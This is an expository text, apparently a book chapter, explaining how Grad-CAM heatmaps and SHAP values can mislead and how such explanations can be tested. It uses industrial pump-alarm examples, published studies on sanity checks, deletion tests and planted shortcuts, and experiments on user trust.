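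Viewers may also take a Grad-CAM map as the answer to a question it doesn't address. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from "Why dog?". Fur texture may separate the two breeds without explaining why the animal is a dog rather than a cat. Grad-CAM addresses only the first question. According to *CASE* (2025), many methods of this type produce nearly identical maps for different classes, so they often fail to isolate the evidence that separates one class from another.

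One remedy is to explain the difference between two class scores. Before ReLU and scaling, the Grad-CAM map for "bearing fault" minus "cavitation" is the first class's map minus the second's. Suppose an early burst has a value of 0.8 in both maps, while a later ripple has 0.3 for bearing fault and 0 for cavitation. The ordinary bearing-fault heatmap is brightest at the burst, which doesn't favour either diagnosis. The difference map highlights only the ripple. An engineer would then know which part of the signal to examine, but would still have to find out whether the ripple's height or its frequency had raised the bearing-fault score relative to cavitation.

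## When do SHAP values mislead?

Even an exactly calculated SHAP value can mislead, because it is relative to background data that the viewer may know nothing about.

### The choice of background

The three-sensor alarm scored 0.80 for a bearing fault. With normal operation as the background, the SHAP values were 0.45 for vibration and 0.25 for temperature. Suppose a developer instead takes the background from minutes when the pump was starting. Pumps shake and warm up as they start, so the classifier gives those minutes high scores, 0.60 on average. The average rises to 0.70 when the alarm's vibration reading is known, 0.75 when its temperature is known, and 0.80 when both are known. Pressure still makes no difference.

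| | Background: normal operation | Background: start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Vibration | 0.45 | 0.075 |
| Temperature | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Against start-up data, vibration adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, an average of 0.075. Temperature adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, an average of 0.125. The ranking of the two sensors has reversed, although the classifier and the readings are the same. Both columns are correct, because strong vibration is unusual in normal operation but common during a start, when the high temperature stands out more. An operator who sees only two coloured bars can't tell which comparison they represent.

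The choice of background data can also change a SHAP value's sign. The *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explains a linear model against a background of zeros and against 100 points drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, and the results differ drastically. With a coefficient of 1, for example, an input of 3 has a SHAP value of 3 against the zeros and about −2 against the second background, whose average is about 5.

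According to *RelShap* (2026), taking the background from the training data rather than the full dataset makes a negligible difference, as long as the two have the same distribution. SHAP values can mislead when the background is shifted or when someone has deliberately skewed it. In a plant, the shift may be accidental. For example, every bearing looks warm in July if the background data was recorded in winter.

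The average output may not match any actual case, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. If 90 background minutes of pump data score 0.02 and ten score 0.82, the base value is 0.10, a score none of those minutes received.

### Correlated sensors

Suppose a classifier adds up contributions from three sensors. During an alarm, vibration contributes 0.25, and two thermocouples on the same bearing contribute 0.15 each. A display that ranks sensors would put vibration first, even though temperature contributes more in total, at 0.30. If the plant had only one thermocouple and the classifier gave it the full weight, temperature would top the list.

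Adding up the duplicates corrects the ranking here because the model is additive. Kumar and colleagues show that this doesn't work in general. If we treat the four scores from normal operation (0.10, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.80) as conditional averages and add a second thermocouple that always agrees with the first, vibration gets 0.50 instead of 0.45. Each thermocouple gets 0.10, so temperature's total falls from 0.25 to 0.20. This happens because vibration adds 0.60 to the score when a temperature is already known and only 0.30 when it isn't. Vibration comes after a temperature reading in half of the possible orders with one thermocouple, and in two thirds of them with two.

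A developer can avoid this by treating both thermocouples as one player before calculating SHAP values. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports grouping with a proof that attributions to single inputs cannot represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and with a positive result for attributions to groups. The developer still has to decide which sensors belong together, and that decision affects the SHAP values.

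### Impossible readings and unused sensors

When inputs are correlated, the interventional version of SHAP also runs the classifier on unrealistic combinations of values. If both thermocouples read 90 °C during the alarm, the software will at some point keep the first at 90 °C and set the second to 60 °C, a value from a normal minute. Two working thermocouples on one bearing never differ that much. The training data contained no such case, so the classifier's output is arbitrary, but SHAP still includes it in the average. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar case in which one input is the product of two others. A classifier that receives pressure, flow and the hydraulic power calculated from them would have to score combinations in which the power doesn't match the pressure and flow.

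People can exploit this weakness to hide a model's bias. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial combinations KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations made the models look fair. A pump classifier can also behave differently on real and artificial inputs, even if nobody intends it, because its training doesn't control its behavior on impossible inputs.

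The conditional version avoids most impossible combinations but can credit an input that the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation, the conditional version gave it a share of the credit because it correlates with the other inputs, even though the model didn't use it. The interventional version gave it zero. A control-room technician trying to stop false alarms might recalibrate a highlighted sensor to no effect, because the classifier doesn't use that sensor. The same property can help an audit reveal that a model depends indirectly on something its developers meant to exclude.

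Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the interventional and conditional versions a "catch-22". Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee reply that the interventional version suits questions about the model and the conditional version suits questions about the data. They first tested this on a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. They reset up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest attribution, and the predicted risk fell much further when the interventional version set the order. They then simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional version recovered more of those 40. Both tests used linear models, so they don't show how well either version works on a neural network.

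Both versions are called SHAP, which can cause confusion. *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) explains a model of 100 decision trees that classified the movements of fishing vessels with 97% accuracy. The methods mostly agreed where attributions were large. But for one feature, the curvature of a vessel's path, TreeSHAP indicated that low values counted against "forward movement", while KernelSHAP indicated the opposite. The researchers suspect that TreeSHAP picked up a complex interaction. Alternatively, the two programs may have calculated different quantities, since Kumar and colleagues classify the original TreeSHAP as conditional and KernelSHAP, in practice, as interventional. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues preferred KernelSHAP's result because vessels moving forward usually travel in a straight line.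 That makes the result more plausible, but the model may still have used curvature in the way TreeSHAP indicated.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even with independent inputs and a sensible background, an attribution may not show how the score responds to a small change in the input. For example, a classifier whose only input is temperature might score 0.80 at 70 °C and average 0.10 over the background. The attributions must add up to the difference, so temperature gets 0.70 whether the score is rising steeply, falling or flat at 70 °C.

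Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers SHAP and every other method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the background. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that some of the background lies outside the small range of readings the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to vary freely outside that range. Both assumptions usually hold for ordinary neural networks.

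Suppose a user wants to infer from the attribution whether the score rises or falls with temperature. Treat "falls" as the default answer. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping that answer, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly switching to "rises", both for the least favourable model. For any rule that relies only on the attributions,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

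A coin flip does equally well, scoring 0.5 on both measures. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the current reading, then changes how each behaves elsewhere until their attributions match.

This worst-case result shows that some network defeats every such rule, but it leaves open whether trained networks do. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined the average case. Under the conditions they set, the attribution had the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the simple one-input curves $ax^n-x$ with a randomly chosen $a$. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In almost every test, SHAP was close to random guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but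 no method did well on images.

The image tests by Bilodeau and colleagues are less relevant to heatmaps than they seem, because they treated each pixel as a separate input, while people read a heatmap by region. A single pixel seldom has much effect on a score, and SHAP estimated its values by hiding whole blocks of pixels. The results for tables are closer to the case of a plant with a few sensor statistics. They are a good reason not to use SHAP to predict the effect of a small change in an input, although SHAP values are not defined to measure that.

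For a question about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly, by changing the input and recording the output. If the output can't change too steeply, they calculate how many trials this takes:

$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the input change, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest output change worth detecting, $L$ is the maximum steepness and $n$ is the number of trials. With a 5% input change, a 1% output change and a steepness of 1, five trials have a 92% chance of detecting the effect of one sensor. Ten inputs that vary together require about 20,000 trials. Developers seldom know the steepness of a real network, so they would have to estimate it or do without the guarantee.

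### When the deciding input gets zero

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, raise a different objection. They prove that there are classifiers for which exact Shapley values give more importance to irrelevant inputs than to relevant ones. The smallest example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1:

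| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the case being explained, both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. The first input alone guarantees this output. If all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with only the first known, 1.25 with only the second known, and 1 with both known. The first input therefore adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and −0.25 if it is revealed second, which SHAP averages to an attribution of zero. The second input adds 0.50 or nothing, so its attribution is 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues find the same pattern in models whose output changes smoothly, so it does not depend on sudden jumps like those in the table.

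*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) calls an input relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. SHAP instead measures how inputs change the expected output, and the second input does raise it when the first is unknown. The attributions also depend on the background data. The paper assumes that inputs are independent and every value is equally likely, which is rarely true of a plant. If every background case had a first input of 0 and a second of 1, the attributions would be −0.5 and 0, and only the relevant input would have a nonzero attribution. The example still refutes the common belief that an attribution of zero means an input didn't matter.

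Marques-Silva and colleagues keep Shapley's rule but blame the payoff SHAP uses, which is the model's average output. They propose a payoff of 1 for a set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction and 0 for any other set. In the example, the first input then gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) also proposes simpler changes to the SHAP software that achieve some of the desired properties.

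A guarantee is hard to check for a complicated model, so nuSHAP, a program by Marques-Silva and colleagues, can check it on a sample of cases instead. But if no other case in the sample has a vibration of exactly 7.93 mm/s, that reading "guarantees" the alarm only because no case contradicts it. Users can count similar values as equal, though the result then depends on how similar they have to be.

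Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked inputs from SHAP and nuSHAP on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, but 0.00 for a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation overstates the result for the small models. The choice of payoff therefore matters a great deal for complicated models, but the comparison does not show which ranking would be more useful to an operator.

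Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom, which makes Shapley's rule unique but has no obvious meaning for explanations. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, the rule splits the output equally between them. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5, although one is a hundred times larger. The equal split is defensible because neither input alone changes the expected output, but it hides a difference that an engineer would probably want to see.

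Most of these disputes arise because the question the explanation should answer is left unstated. Kumar and colleagues conclude that explanations should start from specific uses, and Bilodeau and colleagues want users to define their task before choosing a method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, argues that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a heatmap should come with a statement of them. A label on the screen, such as "compared with normal running at this load", could meet part of this requirement.

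### Sampling error

The simplest way to see the sampling error in approximate SHAP values is to repeat the calculation with different random numbers. These invented results show four of the 40 inputs of a pump classifier, for the same alarm and the same background:

| Input | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration, strongest peak | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Bearing temperature | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
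| Motor current | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Flow | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Vibration and temperature keep their SHAP ranks between runs, but motor current and flow swap. A display that ranked the last two would show the operator an order produced by random sampling. Using four times as many samples would roughly halve the spread between runs. If the runs agree exactly, the developer should check that the software didn't reuse the same random numbers.

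Correlated inputs can increase the spread between repeated SHAP estimates. Chen, Janizek and colleagues repeated the conditional calculation 20 times for a linear model with three inputs. All the estimates were identical when the inputs were independent, but they converged more slowly as the correlation between inputs increased.

The developer has to draw a new background sample for each run to see the error that comes from the background. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found, for one dataset and one model, that SHAP values and rankings became more stable as the background grew, and that the most and least important inputs kept their ranks better than those in the middle. It recommends using as large a background as possible, after a trial with about 100 cases to estimate the computing time.

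Repeating a SHAP calculation reveals only random error. If the background data are unsuitable or the classifier behaves oddly on impossible inputs, every run will be wrong in the same way.

### Causes and advice

The most common misreading is to treat an attribution as a cause, or as advice on what to adjust. Temperature had a SHAP value of 0.25 in the pump alarm, so an operator might direct a fan at the bearing housing. The temperature reading would fall, the score would drop below the threshold and the alarm would stop, but the bearing would still be damaged, because the heat is a result of the damage. Sarpong and Commey note that most attributions can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which seldom hold.

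Attributions can mislead even someone who only wants to change the score. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$ whose input averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0, and an input of 1 gives an output of 2, so its attribution is +2. Since the input is above average and its attribution is positive, a person may decide to raise it further. But the output is highest when the input is 1, so any change would lower it. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) likewise criticises SHAP values for giving little guidance on which way to change an input.

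An attribution near zero is just as easy to misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's result. Their theorem shows that values near zero don't justify that conclusion. In a pump, two effects of flow could cancel out in the average, so an operator who throttled a valve because flow seemed unimportant could change the score considerably.

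In the loan experiment, resetting the inputs with the highest interventional attributions lowered the predicted risk because the model was linear and the researchers reset each input to its average. The experiment didn't show that these changes would make applicants more likely to repay. Likewise, an engineer can enter a lower temperature into the pump classifier to see how the score changes, but needs knowledge of the pump, or a trial on it, to tell whether cooling the bearing would help.

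## How can an explanation be tested before it is shown?

Developers can look for many of these faults before an operator sees a heatmap. Most of the tests need only the classifier and a set of recorded inputs. A sensible first test is whether the heatmap depends on the trained network at all.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. They drew the map for a trained network, replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and drew the map again. They continued layer by layer until nothing the network had learned was left. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. They ran the test on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

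Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the test. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed throughout. Guided Backprop is a pixel-level method that keeps only positive gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM gets its pixel-level gradients from it. A developer who switches from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM for finer detail is therefore replacing a method that passed with one that failed.

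The failing maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird", even if the network relied on something else.

Judging this test by eye is risky. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from a reference image by an average gradient. Its maps for an image of a bird still showed the bird after several groups of layers had random weights, because the pixel values dominate the product. But the signs had become arbitrary, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed maps fell to about zero almost immediately. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP use similar products, so their maps may also keep the shape of the input, although Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP. Developers should compare the signed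 values as well as the pictures.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how one measures change. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM and the two failing methods all scored at the top of the structural similarity index (SSIM), which rates how alike two pictures look. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth blobs on a coarse grid, so they may score as similar even when they mark different places.

A second version of the test requires a full training run, in which a new network is trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Since the shuffled labels are meaningless, a map that explains what the original network learned should change. Grad-CAM's maps changed, becoming more disconnected.

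Later work makes both passes and failures less conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that weight-randomisation results depend on the task and the data. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backprop passed, as did plain gradients. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which presents a Shapley-value method, reports that every method it compared passed on a small network.

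Passing the weight-randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the learned weights. Grad-CAM passes, yet it highlighted a strip of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had prevented their network from using. The test is even easier for KernelSHAP to pass, because KernelSHAP is calculated from the model's outputs, which change when the weights are randomised.

### Deleting and inserting regions

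The deletion test checks whether the highlighted places matter to the prediction. The software removes parts of the input, starting with the highest attribution, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which is roughly the average probability over the whole run. In this invented example, the software blurs a photograph of a corroded pipe a quarter at a time:

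| Share of the image blurred | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attribution first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

The insertion test instead starts with a fully blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a good map gives a large area under the score curve.

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, ran both tests on 200 photographs of hand signs, using a blurred image as the replacement:

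| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Grad-CAM++ produced tighter maps around the fingers than Grad-CAM but scored worse. When Ahmed and Syfullah masked each photograph with its own map, the network's confidence fell by 97% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 54% with Grad-CAM. They conclude that the network uses the whole hand, so Grad-CAM's broader maps better describe what the network uses.

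Deleting pixels in random order is a weak baseline, however. It scatters the deletions over the whole photograph, while deleting in Grad-CAM's order removes compact patches, so some of the difference may come from the shape of the deleted areas. Deleting a patch of the same size from the middle of every picture would be a harder comparison, especially if people usually hold their hands there.

Deleting part of an input may lower the predicted probability simply because the altered input is unlike the training data, even if the deleted part carried no evidence. This is the usual objection to deletion, and Turbé and colleagues also tried to address it.

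*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called Remove and Retrain, in which developers train the model with and without the features that the explanation ranks highest. Because the new model is trained on data with those features missing, a loss of accuracy can't be due to the gaps being unfamiliar. But Krishna and colleagues point out that people often use explanations where they have no access to the model. Retraining also produces a different model, which may rely on different features. If a pump has two thermocouples on one bearing and the original classifier used only the first, a retrained classifier can switch to the second. Accuracy would then hardly fall, making a correct explanation look wrong.

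A team can also vary what replaces the deleted parts of the input. Elisha and colleagues tried black pixels, blur and random noise in their deletion-based tests of photographs, and the trends stayed the same. Papadeas and colleagues had less consistent results with time series, where the better replacement value for SHAP changed with the test. A team should repeat the test with several replacements and ignore any ranking of methods that depends on the replacement.

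Even a good test result covers only one class, so it can't show why a pump classifier chose a bearing fault over cavitation. Elisha and colleagues test a map meant to explain such a choice by deleting its highlighted regions in steps of 10% and recording the gap between the two classes' probabilities. If the map is right, the gap should narrow.

### Planting a shortcut

To test whether a map would show that a network has learned the wrong thing, which deletion can't establish, developers can train a network on a shortcut they planted themselves, so they know what the map should mark.

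Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives a small example with a network that distinguishes cats from automobiles. He put a 5-by-5-pixel white square in the top left corner of every automobile image in the training set and trained a second network on the altered images. The second network classified 98% of test images correctly with the marker and 63% without it. The original network scored 83.5% with the marker and 86.5% without it. The next table shows how often the strongest point of each map fell inside the marker's corner.

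| Network and images | Plain gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, marked images | 0% | 0% |
| Shortcut network, marked images | 96% | 100% |
| Shortcut network, clean images | 56% | 92% |

Grad-CAM's heatmap peaked in the marker's corner on every marked image and on 92% of clean ones. Birchfield also counts the clean-image result in Grad-CAM's favour, because the map can expose the shortcut even when the marker is absent. That would help a developer, but anyone looking at a single clean picture would see a heatmap that peaked on an ordinary corner. The result on marked images is also less impressive than it seems, since the peak was nearly always in that corner. The experiment is a teaching example from a book that an AI model largely wrote, so a team should repeat it on its own classifier.

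Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a larger version with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Their shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each tied to one class. To check whether a network had learned a shortcut, they first added it to images of other classes and counted how many predictions switched. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did.

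They then compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the shortcut, using SSIM, where 1 means identical. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, which the networks used to estimate the age of the bones:

| | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

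SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it considerably when the network ignored it. For the dogs, the plain-gradient maps of the sound network were closer to the ideal (0.76) than those of the faulty one (0.71). Guided Backprop scored highest with the faulty network although it had failed the randomisation test in 2018, probably because it would mark the tag's sharp edges anyway. A planted-shortcut test therefore needs a sound network as a control.

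All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background. A pump classifier could learn a similarly diffuse shortcut, such as a faint electrical hum throughout every recording from one test rig.

Adebayo and colleagues were most concerned with shortcuts that nobody suspects. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one, so the researchers compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on clean images. They conclude that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. However, for three of the four methods on hand X-rays, the two sets of maps were only weakly similar by the researchers' own scale. An engineer would struggle to use that difference, because they seldom have a sound network for comparison and can't tell from a different-looking map what is wrong.

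*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. But it also measures how much explanations differ between networks with and without the shortcut, so it has the same practical difficulty. Neither result is conclusive for control rooms, because Adebayo and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor SHAP and used only images. Their advice for confirming a suspected shortcut applies more widely. Developers should generate explanations for inputs that contain the shortcut, with respect to the class it is tied to.

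### Comparing maps with expert markings

Experts can outline where they see a fault, and software can measure how well the heatmap matches the outline. A common measure is intersection over union, the area marked by both divided by the area marked by either. The pointing game is more lenient and requires only that the heatmap's strongest point fall inside the expert's outline.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven saliency methods against radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). According to Ridley's news report *Solving the 'black box'*, the test covered ten common findings, and all seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists. Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka (2025) note in *AutoSIGHT* that Grad-CAM located the findings better than the other six. It fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated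 shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. Its maps were more accurate when the network was more confident.

Other studies report much better agreement. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM with radiologists' outlines on 912 scans and found a mean intersection over union of 0.72 and a pointing-game score of 0.91. The few tumours the maps missed were typically under 3 mm across or had low contrast. The two studies differed in network, image type and disease, so a good score on one task is weak evidence of a good score on another.

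None of these scores measures faithfulness, because the experts mark what they would use themselves. Suppose a network recognises a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would mark the tube and score badly against a radiologist's outline of the collapsed area, while a map that wrongly marked the lung would score well. A low score can mean that the map is wrong, the network uses different evidence from the experts, or the grid is too coarse. A developer needs the deletion test or a planted shortcut to tell which.

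Many studies test their explanations less thoroughly than this. *PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 chest X-ray heatmaps at an average of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correct predictions, although an operator most needs help when the prediction is wrong. Even so, the reviewers saw attention to image artefacts in 9% of the maps. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) notes that earlier crop disease studies showed selected heatmaps without measuring their agreement with experts.

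### Stability and disagreement

An explanation loses much of its value if tiny changes in the input alter it substantially. To test stability, a developer makes copies of an input, adds noise no larger than the sensors' measurement error, keeps the copies whose prediction barely changes, and compares their explanations. For SHAP, every run should use the same random numbers and background data so that sampling error isn't mistaken for instability.

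Krishna and colleagues define several measures that suit this purpose, although they designed them to compare different methods. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the $k$ most important features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

Feature agreement is the fraction of the top $k$ features that two explanations share. Suppose the top three features for a pump alarm are, in order, vibration, temperature and motor current in one explanation, and vibration, motor current and flow in the other. Two of the three features are shared, so feature agreement is 0.67. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position. Only vibration qualifies, so rank agreement is 0.33. Other measures also compare the signs of the features' contributions.

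A stable explanation can still be wrong. An edge detector is stable, because a little noise hardly moves the edges, but it explains nothing about the network. Conversely, if the network switches from relying on one sensor to relying on another when the input changes slightly, a faithful explanation has to change too.

The results of comparing two methods on the same prediction are just as hard to interpret. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and confirmed that the methods often disagreed.

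They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan. In one, bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other, against it. The interviewee would trust the prediction only with the first explanation. This amounts to choosing the plausible explanation and then using it to judge the model.

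SHAP and Grad-CAM can disagree without either being wrong, because they can answer different questions. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the explanations are right, as the hidden-strip experiment showed. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement produced by training is not independent support for either explanation.

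All these tests assume that nobody is trying to cheat, but people can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

### Test scores and usefulness

An explanation that scores well may still be of little use to people. After their shortcut tests, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. SmoothGrad's maps for the faulty network had matched the ideal map well in the automatic test on dogs, with a score of 0.76. Yet participants who saw SmoothGrad maps and had been warned about possible shortcuts gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only its predictions, and the difference was not statistically significant.

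Only the group that had the same warning and saw TCAV results clearly rejected the faulty network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as the tag. SmoothGrad's high score was partly misleading because its maps for a sound network had scored almost as well (0.73), so the participants may have been right not to read much into them. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study by Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in which attribution maps helped people no more than similar training images did.

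The automatic tests measure how a map relates to the network, but an operator has to decide whether the network is right. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation, deletion and insertion tests on Ahmed and Syfullah's sign-language classifier. The classifier misclassified 40 test images, giving the wrong sign an average probability of 0.81. For five of these errors, Ahmed and Syfullah drew one map for the correct sign and one for the wrong sign, and both maps highlighted the same hand each time. The map for the wrong sign was somewhat broader, but a user would normally see only that map. They would see a confident prediction with the hand highlighted, much as they would for a correct answer.

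## Do saliency maps make people trust a classifier?

In the paper that introduced Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues tested their claim about trust on people. They compared two networks that recognise objects in photographs, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16. VGG-16 scored 79 out of 100 and AlexNet 69 on a measure of how well a network ranks photographs containing an object above those without it. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so participants couldn't tell from the predictions which network was better.

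Fifty-four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet. For each photograph, they saw the predicted class and one map from each network, then rated which network was more reliable, from +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable) through 0 (equal) to −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable). VGG-16's average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper variant of Grad-CAM, and 1.00 with Guided Backprop alone.

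People therefore identified the better network from its maps. But Guided Backprop produced most of the effect, and it did poorly on other tests. In a companion experiment, 43 workers were asked which of two objects in a photograph a map explained. They were right 44% of the time with Guided Backprop, which is no better than guessing, and 61% with Guided Grad-CAM. Guided Backprop had also failed the randomisation test. The people who compared the networks may have preferred the one with the cleaner maps, which in this pair was also the more accurate one.

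Workers in the experiment compared two models, which operators seldom have to do. The plant has already chosen the classifier, and the operator needs to know whether a particular alarm is right. The researchers left out every wrong prediction, so the result can't show whether a map would make anyone more suspicious of a mistake. The workers also had no experience with either network and nothing to lose if it failed, whereas trust, as Lee and See define it, requires something at stake.

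### When the tidier map comes from the less accurate network

The network with the cleaner saliency maps isn't always the better one. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained three versions of a network on pictures of clothing and three on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, in which software slightly alters each training image in the way most likely to fool the network. The third combined adversarial training with a step that blurs some of the network's feature maps.

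The researchers then showed plain-gradient maps (not Grad-CAM) to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw 60 maps, without knowing which version had produced them, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification". The faithfulness scores come from a separate deletion test, where higher is better.

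| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy, clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Faithfulness, clothing | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, small photographs | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The students gave the lowest trust ratings to the most accurate networks. Their choice was partly defensible, because adversarial training made the networks much harder to fool. On clothing pictures altered to cause errors, accuracy was about 68% with adversarial training and under 10% without it. But the students' comments were about how plausible the maps looked. They called the maps from ordinary training "too noisy" and praised the blurred version because it "better matches the object".

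Trust rose by more than a point on a five-point scale, while the maps' faithfulness hardly changed. All three versions used the same photographs, and networks this accurate would give the same answer for most of them. In the Grad-CAM study, the predictions were identical by design. A developer can therefore raise people's trust by changing how the explanation looks, without improving the predictions. Grad-CAM's enlarged heatmaps are always fairly smooth, so their smoothness isn't evidence that the classifier is good. A plant's operators might also trust a more accurate classifier less if its maps were noisier.

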